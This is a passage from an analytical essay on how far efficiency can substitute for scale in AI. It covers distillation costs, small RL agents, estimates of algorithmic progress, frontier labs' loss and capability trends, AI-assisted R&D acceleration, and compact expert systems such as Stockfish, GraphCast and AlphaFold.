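| WebShop | 10 million | 7 billion | 67.2% success | 70% success |
| Household tasks | 5 million | 26 billion | 74.4% success | 67.9% success |

The household result is the most convincing because it averages three runs on 134 tasks the agents had not seen. The lead is about nine tasks. The Crafter and WebShop figures come from the agents' performance during training. The larger model in the household comparison uses about 4 billion parameters for each token, so the agent needs roughly 1/800 as much computation per token.

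Larger models did not always perform better. After training by imitation alone, a household agent with 10 million parameters succeeded on 67.2% of tasks, compared with 41.0% for one with 50 million.

Sorokin and colleagues also trained an agent with 12.6 million parameters to play Crafter from images. It averaged 18.5 achievements after 50 million decisions of practice. Published results for GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5 are 16.9 and 15.0, but those models played from text descriptions under different test conditions, and the small agent had trained specifically for this game. The agent is a good example of a small system that is sufficient for one task, though it would be useless for almost anything else.

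All these agents first learned by imitating larger models. The largest sets of demonstrations for the three text environments contained between about 43,000 and 85,000 decisions, and the agents needed roughly 1,200 to 2,200 demonstrated decisions to succeed at all. Demonstrations probably help, as the basic skills did in the parity experiment, because an agent that never succeeds earns no reward to learn from. Since every agent that went on to practise had imitated a larger model first, we don't know whether practice alone would have worked.

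But an agent can learn to outperform the larger model that taught it. During practice, its rewards come from the environment, which registers whether the right object is in the right place, so the larger model's mistakes no longer limit it. This works only where success can be checked automatically, as in a game. A company could reward a sorting model for matching the departments its staff chose, but there is no such check for a program that writes sympathetic replies to complaints.

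### What distillation costs

Training DistilBERT took 3% as much compute as training BERT, or 103% if we include the compute used to train BERT, its teacher. The right figure depends on whether someone would have trained BERT anyway.

Busbridge, Shidani and colleagues (2025) studied the question in *Distillation Scaling Laws*, using models of 143 million to 12.6 billion parameters. The student learned from the probabilities that the teacher gave to every possible next token, which contain more information than the text alone. The compute required has three parts. For a 1-billion-parameter student trained on 100 billion tokens and a 7-billion-parameter teacher trained on 140 billion, the short formulas give the following estimates.

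| Cost | Formula | FLOP |
|---|---|---|
| Training the student | 6 × student size × student's tokens | 0.6 × 10^21 |
| Running the teacher on the student's text | 2 × teacher size × student's tokens | 1.4 × 10^21 |
| Training the teacher | 6 × teacher size × teacher's tokens | 5.9 × 10^21 |

The total is about 13 times what training the student alone takes. Even if the teacher is already trained, it is more than three times as much, and the developer could have used the difference to train the student on more text.

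Busbridge and colleagues found that distillation uses compute more efficiently than direct training only if the teacher already exists or has other uses, and the student's training stays below a certain amount of compute or text, which rises with the student's size. For someone who wants a single small model and has no teacher, direct training is more efficient. With enough text and compute, direct training always catches up with distillation. These findings support the argument that many uses can share the cost of one large model, but they contradict any claim that training a small model through a large one inherently takes less compute.

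A better teacher model can also produce a worse student, an effect Busbridge and colleagues call the capacity gap. As the teacher improves, its predictions become harder for a weak student to imitate, and eventually the student stops benefiting. When the researchers counted the compute for both training and running the teacher, the best teacher was only slightly larger than the student. A developer who wants a small model may therefore gain nothing by training it directly on the predictions of the world's largest model.

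These results are about predicting general web text, which takes billions of tokens to learn. A bounded task can need much less data. A teacher model with 70 billion parameters would use 2.8 × 10^18 FLOP to label 100,000 support messages of 200 tokens each, about six hours of work for one A100 chip. At that scale, the cost of running the teacher hardly matters to a company, as long as somebody else has paid to train it.

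### Three kinds of dependence

Narrow systems differ in what they take from other models.

| What the system takes | Examples |
|---|---|
| Training data | TinyStories models, ZeroHero agents |
| A starting model | Medical versions of Gemma, the pruned Llama, fine-tuned BERT |
| Nothing | The conditional random field that found names, BloombergGPT |

Some systems take both data and a starting model from general models, like the small models that Belcak and colleagues propose to fine-tune on a large model's answers. According to Busbridge and colleagues, Google has used distillation in its Gemma family, so a hospital that fine-tunes a Gemma model may be relying indirectly on a larger model.

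A system built independently of other models isn't necessarily cheap or narrow. BloombergGPT, for example, had 50 billion parameters, cost millions of dollars, and took half its training text from general sources. The conditional random field was cheap and independent, but it needed people to label documents very similar to the ones it would process.

Developers can also depend on a large model without depending on a frontier model. The teacher models for the ZeroHero text agents had between 7 and 27 billion parameters, and the starting models for much of the medical work were of similar size or smaller. Developers need such a model to exist, but they can keep using the same one as long as the performance the task requires doesn't change.

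Developers of narrow systems will depend on large general models for longer if the standard they must meet keeps rising. Several medical models fell behind because newer general models overtook the ones they were built from, and a company that wants to match the best available system would have to keep rebuilding its own from better models. Some tasks may also be too hard for any existing model. The ZeroHero agents learned only from successful attempts, so this method would not work for a task at which the teacher model never succeeds. The developer would then need people to demonstrate the task, a way to break it into easier steps, or a more capable model.

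## How far efficiency replaces scale

A company that needs AI to sort messages to a fixed standard can wait for better methods and data to lower the cost of meeting it. Frontier developers mostly use the same improvements to build more capable systems. How far efficiency can replace scale depends on how fast the cost of a given level of capability is falling, and on how much of the frontier's recent progress came from better methods instead of more compute.

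### Measuring the fall in compute

Epoch AI describes two ways to estimate software progress. The simpler one is to choose a level of capability, find the models that reached it with the least training compute at each date, and fit a line through them. If the first model to reach some exam score used 10^24 FLOP, and a model released two years later needed 10^22, the required compute fell a hundredfold in two years, or tenfold a year. The other way is to write down a formula relating capability to compute and release date, then fit it to many models. This uses more data, but the estimate will be wrong if the formula is wrong.

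In *Algorithmic progress in language models* (2024), Ho and colleagues statistically analysed hundreds of language models and concluded that better algorithms had made training about 22,000 times more efficient between 2012 and 2023. That is equivalent to a steady rate of about 2.5 times per year. Much later work has built on this early estimate.

Later researchers had trouble measuring capability over long periods because models soon get nearly everything right on any given test. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025), by researchers at Epoch AI and Google DeepMind, combines many tests into one scale, much as one could compare students who sat different exams by using other students who sat both. Its estimates of efficiency gains were higher than earlier ones but broadly consistent with them.

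Aaron Scher's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025) gives a much higher estimate. The main objection is that a few inefficient models drive the result. Suppose the first model to reach a certain level used ten times more compute than the methods of its day required. If methods then improve sixfold in a year, and the next developer wastes no compute, the line through the two models shows a sixtyfold fall in compute, with a factor of ten from avoiding waste and a factor of six from better methods.

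The estimates of pretraining progress that Epoch AI collected range from about 1.1 to 300 times a year. Lines fitted to a handful of models can give absurd results, such as 30,000 times a year. Much of the trouble is that companies often don't disclose how much compute they used. The statistical models also tend to rest on the false assumption that every developer has equally good methods at any given date. Parker Whitfill has argued that correcting for this could make estimated progress up to nine times slower than in one published estimate. Other errors could make the estimates too low. None of them fully counts improvements in reinforcement learning and other training after pretraining, which have mattered a great deal since 2024.

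Comparing two models directly avoids some of these problems. OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b used about as much training compute as GPT-3 but did far better on the MMLU exam. Epoch AI worked out how much more compute the older methods would have needed to reach the newer score, and found that training efficiency had improved by a factor of two to five each year.

The best guess in Epoch AI's review is that the compute needed to reach a given level of capability falls tenfold a year, with an 80% range of twofold to fiftyfold. The uncertainty compounds each year. If reaching some level of capability takes $100 million of compute today, a tenfold yearly fall would cut the cost to $100,000 in three years. A twofold yearly fall would cut it to $12.5 million, and a fiftyfold fall to $800.

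### Gains that grow with scale

An efficiency gain of tenfold a year is hard to reconcile with how similar older and newer models are. GPT-2 and DeepSeek-V3 came out almost six years apart, so at that rate DeepSeek-V3 should be about a million times more efficient. It has many refinements, but both models are transformers, the type of neural network behind nearly all current language models.

In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) tried to find out where the efficiency came from by removing well-known improvements from a small modern transformer and measuring how much more compute it then needed to reach the same loss. Most of the individual changes improved efficiency by less than a factor of two. The gains also overlapped. Multiplying them together predicted that the modern network would be 21.7 times as efficient as an older design, but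 it was 7.9 times as efficient.

The LSTM, an older design, reads text one token at a time and carries forward a running memory of what it has read. A transformer can relate each token directly to all the earlier ones. Gundlach and colleagues trained both kinds at several sizes, none above 29 million parameters, and plotted loss against compute. The transformer's loss fell more steeply as compute grew, so the LSTM needed an increasing multiple of the transformer's compute to reach the same loss.

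According to Epoch AI's account of the paper, the transformer's advantage was 6.3-fold at 10^15 FLOP and 26-fold at 3 × 10^16, so it grew by a factor of about 2.6 with each tenfold increase in compute. If that continued up to 10^23 FLOP, roughly the scale of a notable model in 2023, the total gain would be over 20,000-fold. That is close to Ho and colleagues' figure, even though it comes from very few inventions.

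The paper's current version gives somewhat different numbers. The gap is 7.9-fold at a fairly high loss and 29-fold at a lower one, and the total gain at 2023 levels of compute is 3,360-fold. Replacing LSTMs with transformers contributes a factor of 352, and the Chinchilla rule for dividing compute between model size and data contributes a factor of 3.7. The benefit of that rule also grows with scale, because the ratio recommended by the older rule gets further from the best one as compute increases. Together, these two scale-dependent changes give a gain of about 1,300-fold, and all other changes contribute only a further factor of 2.6. Because the gains multiply, Gundlach and colleagues compare them on a logarithmic scale, on which the two changes make up 88% of the total.

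The difference between 20,000 and 3,360 shows how fragile the extrapolation is. The experiments stopped at about 10^18 FLOP, so the estimate extends the curves by another five orders of magnitude. The total also leaves out the effect of better training data, which Gundlach and colleagues considered too uncertain to include.

Their result does explain how measured progress can be fast when researchers invent little. Suppose nobody changed the transformer for ten years, but training budgets grew every year. The transformer would seem to become more efficient each year compared with an LSTM trained on the same budget. Someone plotting the figures would report rapid software progress, even though a comparison with the first year's transformer would show none.

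### What this means for small systems

If most of the gain from algorithmic progress appears only at large scale, a developer with a small budget gets much less of it. Gundlach and colleagues conclude that this progress has helped developers with plenty of compute more than smaller ones. A yearly rate measured at the frontier would then overstate the gain for a company training its own message sorter from scratch.

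A small model can still be trained with a lot of compute. By the usual formula, the smallest Llama 2 used 8.4 × 10^22 FLOP, close to the scale at which Gundlach and colleagues estimate the full gain. The model gpt-oss-20b, with about 20 billion parameters, used as much training compute as GPT-3, which has 175 billion. Models like these can get most of the scale-dependent gain and still be cheap to run. A company misses out only if it insists on training its own model from scratch, and most companies can download one that someone else has trained.

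Davidson (2026), in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, argues that scale-dependence inflates leading developers' efficiency figures only slightly. In an example with invented numbers, a company uses 3 × 10^25 FLOP to train a model that last year's methods would have needed 10^26 FLOP to match, an efficiency gain of about 3.3 times. At last year's scale of 10^25 FLOP, the new methods might produce a model that last year's methods would need 2.5 × 10^25 FLOP to match, a gain of 2.5 times. The difference is small because the training budget only tripled in between. But the same new methods might do very little for someone who trains at a ten-thousandth of the frontier's scale.

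At small compute budgets, better data seems to help more than better training recipes. Patel and Han (2026), in *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, took the publicly known training recipe and the best-known public text collection from each year between 2019 and 2025, and trained small models on combinations of the two. With 10^19 FLOP, about 22 hours on one A100 chip, newer data cut the compute needed by a factor of 12.0 and newer recipes by a factor of 3.7. The two gains were mostly independent, so together they cut the compute needed about 44-fold over six years, or 1.9-fold a year.

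That is far below ten times a year. But Patel and Han used only public methods and tested the models on ten fairly easy question sets, so their figure may understate what the leading companies have achieved. They also suspect that careful data filtering matters less for big models, which have room to learn from mediocre text as well. They think work on model design helped mainly by preventing the many failures that occur as models and computer clusters grow, which made very large training runs possible.

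Past efficiency gains may have favoured large systems more because researchers were looking for such gains than because efficiency naturally favours scale. Training budgets were growing about fivefold a year, so researchers had good reason to favour methods that would work at larger scales. A method that helped only small training runs would soon have been obsolete at the frontier. People who wanted efficient small systems might therefore discover a lot that others had ignored.

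The NanoGPT speedrun, a public contest, gives this reply some support. Volunteers compete to train a small language model to a fixed standard as fast as possible on the same hardware. The Decoder's *METR introduces a new metric to calculate exactly when AI agents become* reports that the training time has fallen from about 45 minutes in May 2024 to under two minutes, a 33-fold speed-up in 82 steps. Gains that depend on scale can't explain this, since the target never got bigger. Some of the steps made the chips work faster without reducing the arithmetic, so the compute probably fell by less than 33-fold.

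METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI systems, estimated that each 1% speed-up took the volunteers about 16 hours of work, worth around $2,500. At that price, the whole improvement cost a little under $900,000 in labour. METR stresses that its estimate is very uncertain, and most of the hours went into ideas that failed. Still, that is tiny compared with what frontier developers spend, which suggests that small systems have had little attention and that a modest effort could improve them substantially.

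### What small and open models can now do

*Intelligence per Watt* (Saad-Falcon, Narayan and colleagues, 2025) used one million real queries, a mix of ordinary chat and reasoning questions, to test more than 20 models that can run on a personal computer. The models answered 88.7% of the queries successfully, though success varied by subject.

Success here means a local model answered accurately, even if a frontier model would have answered better. This is the right kind of test for sufficiency. But there were too many answers for people to grade, so the result relies on automatic judging, which can miss errors a specialist would notice. The 88.7% is also for the models as a group, with each query going to whichever local model handles it best, so someone who installs just one should expect a lower success rate.

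The share of queries that local models could handle rose from 23.2% in 2023 to 71.3% in 2025, and accuracy per watt improved 5.3-fold. Some of that improvement came from better chips. The models could also use up to 20 billion parameters per token, twice the limit that Belcak and colleagues suggested for a small language model.

All of the queries were single-turn, with one message to the model and one reply. The study therefore didn't cover long conversations or agents that work for hours, use tools and have to recover from their own mistakes. If a model got each step of a ten-step job right 88.7% of the time, it would complete the job without an error only 30% of the time. The study supports using small models for a large share of everyday questions, but it provides little evidence about whether they could do an employee's job.

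Other developers also soon match the frontier's abilities. ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* puts Chinese developers about six or seven months behind American ones. Several of them release open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download. A company that needs a model as capable as today's best public one may therefore soon be able to run one on its own machines.

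Open-weight models can be large, though, and the largest need expensive hardware. The lag also depends on having a frontier to follow. Chinese developers can train on the outputs of American models, copy methods that others have proved, and use the same specialised training data. ChinaTalk estimates that they would be 13 or 14 months behind if they couldn't follow so closely, which would mean that about half of their speed in catching up depends on someone else having gone first.

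### OpenAI's record of its own progress

It is harder to tell how much frontier progress came from efficiency, because companies keep most of the relevant figures secret. In November 2026, OpenAI published the pretraining loss of its models since GPT-3.5 as part of a proposal for shared limits on development. It measured the losses on a sample of its own code that it had kept out of training, so they are not comparable with Chinchilla's, which were measured on ordinary text.

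Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, linked several levels of loss to new abilities.

| Loss | Model | Ability |
|---|---|---|
| About 0.99 | GPT-3.5 | Fluent conversation |
| About 0.91 | GPT-4 | Productive use of step-by-step reasoning |
| Below 0.8 | Recent models | Transformative abilities in fields such as cybersecurity and mathematics |
| About 0.76 | A model OpenAI tried on open problems | Groundbreaking mathematical results |

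At a loss of 0.99, a model typically gives the right token a probability of 37%, and at 0.76, 47%. Pachocki expects further transformative abilities at a loss of around 0.68 to 0.70 but says he doesn't know what they will be. Nobody could have written the table in advance either. It matches abilities to losses after the fact, and the models were improving in other ways at the same time.

Zvi Mowshowitz points out in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* that pretraining loss hardly changed between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, which came out almost three years apart. In a METR analysis, *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026) fitted two straight lines to OpenAI's figures. Loss fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by about 0.156 a year afterwards, 7.1 times as fast.

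### Progress without lower loss

OpenAI's models became much more capable during the years when their loss was nearly flat. The clearest evidence is in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026), a reply by Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer and the first author of the 2020 scaling-law paper. Kaplan published Anthropic's own loss curve, which also falls over time, and stressed that loss leaves out everything a model gains from reinforcement learning. IT之家's *Anthropic 回应 OpenAI“AI 限速”倡议*, a Chinese news report on the reply, gives the following figures for OpenAI's models, with scores from Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index.

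| Model | Pretraining loss | Capability score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | About 0.904 | 127 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |
| o1 | About 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |

GPT-4.5 had the lowest loss of the four models, but both reasoning models scored higher. Similarly, Anthropic's Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet had almost the same loss, but their scores rose from 130 to 133 and then 140. *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) attributes much of the gap between GPT-4o and o3 to reinforcement learning.

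Reinforcement learning used training compute efficiently, if Ord is right that it still added only a little to the total when OpenAI trained o1 and o3. But it moved some of the cost to users, and developers may not be able to repeat such a gain for so little training compute.

According to Kaplan in the same news report, most of the Claude models that Anthropic released in 2026 took less than 10^26 FLOP to train, and many took far less. Epoch AI estimates that Grok 4, from July 2025, took five times that limit. So a developer could release strong new models in 2026 without matching the largest training run of the year before. But Anthropic releases smaller models alongside its best ones, and the most capable may have taken more than 10^26 FLOP.

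### Explaining the fall in OpenAI's loss

Some of the difference between OpenAI's slow and fast periods could be measurement error. Mowshowitz reports that Ord suspects the shape of the graph is an artefact, and that OpenAI concedes its test sample is small. The whole record also includes only 13 models, so the slope since February 2026 is based on few points.

OpenAI also changed how it divides text into tokens when it introduced GPT-4o, and may not have corrected for this. The new vocabulary is larger, and if each token therefore holds more text, each is harder to predict. The change would then have hidden some progress in 2024 and made the earlier slope look too flat. It can't have caused the drop in 2026, because it happened almost two years earlier.

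A result from Microsoft is some evidence that the drop is real. With OpenAI's permission, Microsoft tested its MAI-2 model on the same code, using the same tokens, and got a loss of 0.819, close to that of the model underlying GPT-5.6 Sol and well below GPT-4's 0.91.

If the drop is real, the simplest explanation is that several years of research and investment produced results at once. OpenAI attributes the acceleration mostly to long-term research and compute, and less to automation. *gw's Shortform* (gw, 2026), a LessWrong thread, gives a fuller account based on public statements. OpenAI had failed to scale up pretraining for about two years. Its president, Greg Brockman, then described Spud, a model from around March 2026, as the combined result of two years of research. Once the company had fixed its problems, it could also use the computing power it had built up in the meantime.

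On this account, the seven-fold acceleration is partly an artifact of OpenAI applying improvements some time after discovering them. If it had applied each one immediately, the loss would have fallen more steadily, with a less sharp bend in 2026. gw presents this as the explanation that alternatives have to improve on, but doesn't claim that it is definitely true.

The scaling law gives a rough idea of how much compute alone could have done, although nobody knows the lowest possible loss on OpenAI's code. If that floor is 0.3, going from 0.90 to 0.76 removes about a quarter of the reducible loss, which would take about 4 times the compute under the corrected Chinchilla formula. If the floor is 0.6, the same drop removes nearly half and would take about 34 times the compute. Neither number is reliable, because the exponents come from ordinary text and 2022 methods. But a fourfold increase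 is well within reach of a company whose computing power has grown fourfold a year, whereas if the drop needed 34 times the compute, it almost certainly required better methods as well. Until OpenAI publishes the training compute for these models, outsiders can't say how much compute and methods each contributed.

Help from AI itself is a weaker explanation for the start of the acceleration. According to OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), its agents could complete 23% of research tasks lasting two to four hours in March 2026. By then the acceleration had already begun, and the models responsible had been in preparation for some time. The rate had doubled to 46% by October, so AI may have contributed more to later models. OpenAI says that AI contributed meaningfully to the design of the most recent ones, but that people remain central to the work.

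METR's experiment with the NanoGPT speedrun also points to a limited role at that stage. METR gave six AI models up to $10,000 each to improve on a record from March 2026. GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.8 made real gains of about 1% and 1.5%, while GPT-5 and Opus 4.1 made none. Volunteers had already optimised the program heavily, so further gains were unusually hard to find. Newer models may also do better.

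### Anthropic's acceleration

The case that AI assistance is speeding up progress is stronger at Anthropic. METR spent 11 weeks there, looking at internal data and interviewing about 15 employees. It found that the company's scores on its capability index had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8), according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* METR was "confident" that faster growth in training compute was not the cause. It tentatively estimated that AI assistance accounted for about 80% of the acceleration by October 2026.

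METR's finding is about the extra speed of progress and doesn't mean that training compute had stopped mattering. If Anthropic's training compute kept growing at its usual rate, it would still have produced its usual share of the progress.

Outsiders can't check most of the reasoning because Anthropic redacted a majority of the evidence that METR found most informative, according to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). METR also says that much of this evidence was open to several interpretations. Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, reports that the estimated speed-up ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 times depending on how METR analyses the tests, and drops to 1.4 times when METR includes models from other companies. Much of the evidence also comes from tasks with clear answers, where progress is easiest to make and to measure.

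A rival explanation is that Anthropic scaled up reinforcement learning later than OpenAI did. Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* dates a 90% acceleration in the best models' scores to April 2024, roughly when reasoning models and heavier reinforcement learning arrived. In the LessWrong thread *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, nostalgebraist argues that this acceleration happened only at OpenAI. Anthropic's scores showed no such change in 2024 but sped up by a similar factor in late 2025. If large-scale reinforcement learning caused OpenAI's acceleration, it could also have caused Anthropic's.

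The timing partly fits METR's findings, since METR also thinks factors other than AI assistance played a larger role in late 2025. The two accounts differ on what has happened since. A single delayed change should increase the speed of progress once and then leave it steady, whereas growing help from AI should make progress keep accelerating. A few more models should help distinguish between the two accounts.

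Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, accepts that AI made researchers more productive but argues that METR gives it too much credit. Finding a better method takes researchers to think of ideas and computation to test them. He uses a model in which

Software progress ∝ labour^0.55 × research compute^0.45

If AI doubles the effective amount of labour and nothing else changes, progress speeds up by only 46%. To double the speed, a company also has to double its research compute, and it has a strong reason to do so because its researchers have twice as many ideas to test. When Tadepalli accounts for this extra compute, AI's share of the acceleration falls below half.

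Employees using Anthropic's most capable internal model reported being about 12 times as productive on average. According to the formula, a twelvefold increase in labour with research compute held constant would make progress nearly four times as fast, about double the speed-up that METR measured. Either people overestimate how much AI helps them, too few of them had the best model for long enough, or the shortage of compute for experiments limits progress more than the formula implies.

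Tadepalli's argument makes it harder to claim that efficiency can replace scale at the frontier. A better method may reduce the compute needed to train the next model, but its developers may have run thousands of experiments to find it, and the model's training compute doesn't include those experiments. A company that later uses the method to build a message sorter doesn't have to repeat them.

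## Where extra capability stops paying

Better methods reduce the resources needed to reach every level of performance. How much performance is worth the resources depends on how a system's value changes as it improves, which varies greatly between tasks.

| Kind of task | What an improvement is worth | Example | Can a system be sufficient? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Threshold | Little, once the system meets the bar | Predicting the shape of a single protein | Yes |
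| Long tail of rare cases | A lot, as long as rare failures do serious harm | Driving | Yes, but the last improvements may cost the most |
| Contest | A lot, as long as rivals keep improving | Chess between programs | Only against an opponent who stands still |
| Open-ended search | Whatever the next discovery is worth | New mathematics | No, because nobody can set the bar in advance |

A task can belong in more than one row. Sorting support messages is mostly a threshold task, but the rare report of a gas leak puts part of it in the second row.

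### Expert performance at modest size

Some of the world's best AI systems for a specific task are tiny compared with language models. Stockfish, for example, is a chess engine that searches through possible moves and uses a neural network to judge the positions it reaches. That network had about 10.5 million parameters in January 2021, according to cp4space's *The neural network of the Stockfish chess engine* (2021). In a later version, the first layer had about 69 million parameters, connecting 22,528 inputs to 3,072 neurons.

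The developers don't publish the training compute for that later version, but we can estimate it roughly. A chess position has at most 32 pieces, and each piece switches on only one input for each player's point of view. Evaluating a position therefore takes perhaps 300,000 operations, and training on it takes about three times as many. Stockfish 19, released in September 2026, was trained on hundreds of billions of positions. One pass through 500 billion positions would take about 5 × 10^17 FLOP. Even ten passes would take less than a ten-thousandth of the compute used to train the smallest Llama 2 model.

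GraphCast, which Google DeepMind published in 2023, forecasts global weather up to ten days ahead. It has about 37 million parameters and trained for about four weeks on 32 of Google's TPU v4 chips. AlphaFold 2, which the same company presented in 2020, predicts a protein's 3D shape from the sequence of its building blocks. It has about 93 million parameters and trained for about 11 days on 64 older chips. Multiplying the chips' combined rated speed by the training time gives an upper limit on the compute used to train each model.

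| System | Parameters | Training compute (FLOP) | Main training data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stockfish's network | About 70 million | Roughly 5 × 10^17 per pass | Chess positions with scores from another engine |
| GraphCast | 37 million | At most 2 × 10^22 | 39 years of reconstructed global weather |
| AlphaFold 2 | 93 million | At most 8 × 10^21 | Protein structures from laboratories, and protein sequences |
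| Smallest Llama 2, for comparison | 7 billion | 8.4 × 10^22 | 2 trillion tokens of text |

All three have held up well. Stockfish has won every main event of the Top Chess Engine Championship since 2020. GraphCast beat the leading physics-based forecast, from the European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts, on 90% of 1,380 measures. The Centre put its own AI model, AIFS, into daily operation in February 2025. NOAA, the American weather agency, followed in December 2025 with a fine-tuned version of GraphCast. Both agencies still run physics-based models.

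AlphaFold 2 had a median score of 92.4 out of 100 at CASP, a contest to predict protein structures that laboratories have worked out but not yet published. Scientists regard a score of about 90 as comparable to a laboratory result. Once a prediction is about as accurate as the experiment that would check it, a more accurate prediction of the same structure has little value. Biologists then turned to harder questions, and AlphaFold 3 (2024) also predicts how proteins fit together with DNA and drug molecules.

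These tasks share several advantages. Each has a huge supply of examples, or a simulator to produce them, and a clear score: the result of the game, the observed weather, or the measured position of the atoms. They are also closed domains. A chess position contains nearly everything relevant to the next move, whereas a customer's complaint may refer to anything in the world.

The small models also depend on a lot of work that isn't counted in their size or training compute. Leela, a chess engine with a larger neural network, scored the positions used to train Stockfish. GraphCast trained on weather records made by combining old observations with a physics-based model, and AlphaFold trained on protein structures that laboratories around the world took about 50 years to collect. Few bounded tasks have had nearly as much work put into their data, so these successes are weak evidence about what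 a company could build with a few thousand examples.

### The same engine against people and against rivals

Chess strength is measured in Elo ratings, and the difference between two players' ratings predicts the result of a match. Stockfish 18 was stronger than any human even on old or low-end hardware, according to its developers. It gained up to 46 Elo points over version 17, and version 19 added up to 44 more. A 44-point advantage means scoring about 56% against the older version. That makes no difference to someone who wants an engine that can beat a grandmaster, but it could decide an engine championship.

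A larger model doesn't always do better in a contest, though. A chess engine with a larger network needs more time for each position, so it examines fewer positions before its clock runs out. In the TalkChess thread *Threat inputs and engine eval stability* (2026), a Stockfish contributor called sscg13 estimated from scaling data that a 300-megabyte network would be around 100 Elo points weaker than a 100-megabyte one. Another participant had found the larger network only marginally stronger.

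### How the size of a board sets the requirement

It is usually hard to tell how much compute a task requires, because harder tasks differ from easier ones in many other ways. *Scaling Scaling Laws with Board Games* (Jones, 2021) avoided this problem by keeping the game and learning method the same and changing only the board size.

The game was Hex, in which two players take turns placing pieces on a diamond-shaped board, and the first to connect their own two sides wins. Jones trained about 200 models on boards from 3 × 3 to 9 × 9 using AlphaZero, a method in which a program learns by playing itself. A neural network suggests promising moves, a search examines them, and the network learns from the stronger play that results. Jones measured the models' strength by comparing them with MoHex, a program that plays perfectly on boards up to 9 × 9.

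On every board, the best performance for a given amount of compute followed the same pattern. With very little compute, the models played at random. Beyond a certain point, strength rose by about 500 Elo points for every tenfold increase in compute, until it levelled off at perfect play. The compute needed for perfect play rose about sevenfold each time the board grew by one row and one column. Six such steps separate a 3 × 3 board from a 9 × 9 board, so the larger board needed about 118,000 (7^6) times as much compute.

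This is direct evidence that the task determines how much compute is needed. The method and rules stayed the same, so the larger board alone accounts for the extra compute. Once a model plays perfectly, more compute can't improve its results. Even on the 9 × 9 board, a model reached perfect play in just under three hours on one consumer graphics card.

The same result suggests that a bounded task can still require a huge amount of compute. Hex is as clearly bounded on a 19 × 19 board as on a 9 × 9 board. But if the sevenfold growth continued and training time rose in step with compute, that graphics card would need about six days to learn perfect play on an 11 × 11 board and about 97,000 years on a 19 × 19 board. Nobody has checked that the pattern extends that far, and learning to play well would take much less time than learning to play perfectly.

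Jones could also predict the compute needed on large boards from results on small ones. Such predictions would be very useful to a company deciding whether it can afford a system, but most work, including dentistry, has no equivalent of board size to extrapolate from.

Compute at run time can replace some training. On the 9 × 9 board, a model with ten times as much training needed about one fifteenth as much search during play to reach the same strength. Extra training therefore saves more run-time compute in total when people use the system more often.

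### The price of reliability

Many tasks have no ceiling that a system reaches cleanly. Errors become rarer as compute grows, and the question is what each reduction costs. Suppose that errors follow a power law in compute C:

Error rate ∝ C^(−a)

Cutting errors by a factor of k then multiplies the compute by k^(1/a). Everything depends on the exponent a.

| Exponent a | Where it comes from | Compute to halve errors | Compute to cut errors tenfold |
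|---|---|---|---|
| 0.15 | Illustration | × 102 | × 4.6 million |
| 0.18 | Reducible loss of language models, corrected Chinchilla fit | × 49 | × 400,000 |
| 0.5 | Illustration | × 4 | × 100 |
| 1.25 | Odds of losing at Hex, from Jones's results | × 1.7 | × 6 |

The exponents 0.15 and 0.5 are hypothetical. Raising accuracy from 99% to 99.9% means cutting errors tenfold. If a developer's compute grew fivefold a year and its methods stayed the same, that would take nine and a half years at an exponent of 0.15 and just under three years at 0.5.

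The exponents are for different quantities, so they show how widely the compute needed for improvement can vary, but not which task is harder. The language-model figure is for loss, which may fall more slowly than the mistakes that users notice. The Hex figure comes from the 500 Elo points that a tenfold increase in compute adds. By the definition of Elo, 500 points multiply the odds of beating a fixed opponent by 10^(500/400), or about 18, so the odds of losing fall by the same factor. This holds only below perfect play. *AlphaZero Neural Scaling and Zipf's Law* (2024) reports that Neumann and Gros found similar scaling with compute in two other board games, Connect Four and Pentago.

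Errors may also have a floor that more pretraining compute can't lower. *Pretraining Scaling Laws for Generative Evaluations of Language Models* (2025) fitted error on tests with written answers to a power law in pretraining compute plus a constant, which is the floor. The constant shrank when the model was given several attempts at each problem and needed only one to be right, and it had effectively disappeared by about 100 attempts.

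More attempts help only if something can pick out the right one. A proof checker can do this in mathematics, so reliability there takes far fewer resources than one would expect from single-attempt figures. This approach doesn't work for a procedure like pulling a tooth, which can be done only once.

### Rare cases on the road

Driving is a bounded task with a familiar standard, since millions of people do it well enough every day, but it includes many kinds of rare situations. Waymo's *10 AI Lessons from Driving 200+ Million Fully Autonomous Miles* (2026) reports that the company's cars encounter one-in-a-million events every week because they drive millions of miles in that time.

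Running the same driving system in many cars makes its rare mistakes much more visible. Suppose the system makes a certain dangerous mistake once in 10 million miles. A person with the same weakness who drove 13,000 miles a year would make it about once in 770 years, so probably nobody would ever find out. A fleet that drives 5 million miles a week would make it about every two weeks. The risk per mile is the same, but regulators and newspapers will notice the fleet's accidents and may demand a higher standard than they do of people.

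In *Scaling Laws of Motion Forecasting and Planning*, Baniodeh, Goel and colleagues (2025) at Waymo measured how more compute affects driving models. They used 447,000 hours of driving by human safety drivers. Their models took five seconds of movement and predicted what up to eight road users would do over the next 11 seconds. The team trained 84 models with between 900,000 and 118 million parameters. They then fine-tuned models from the series to plan the movements of a car following a route, and tested them in 30-second simulations.

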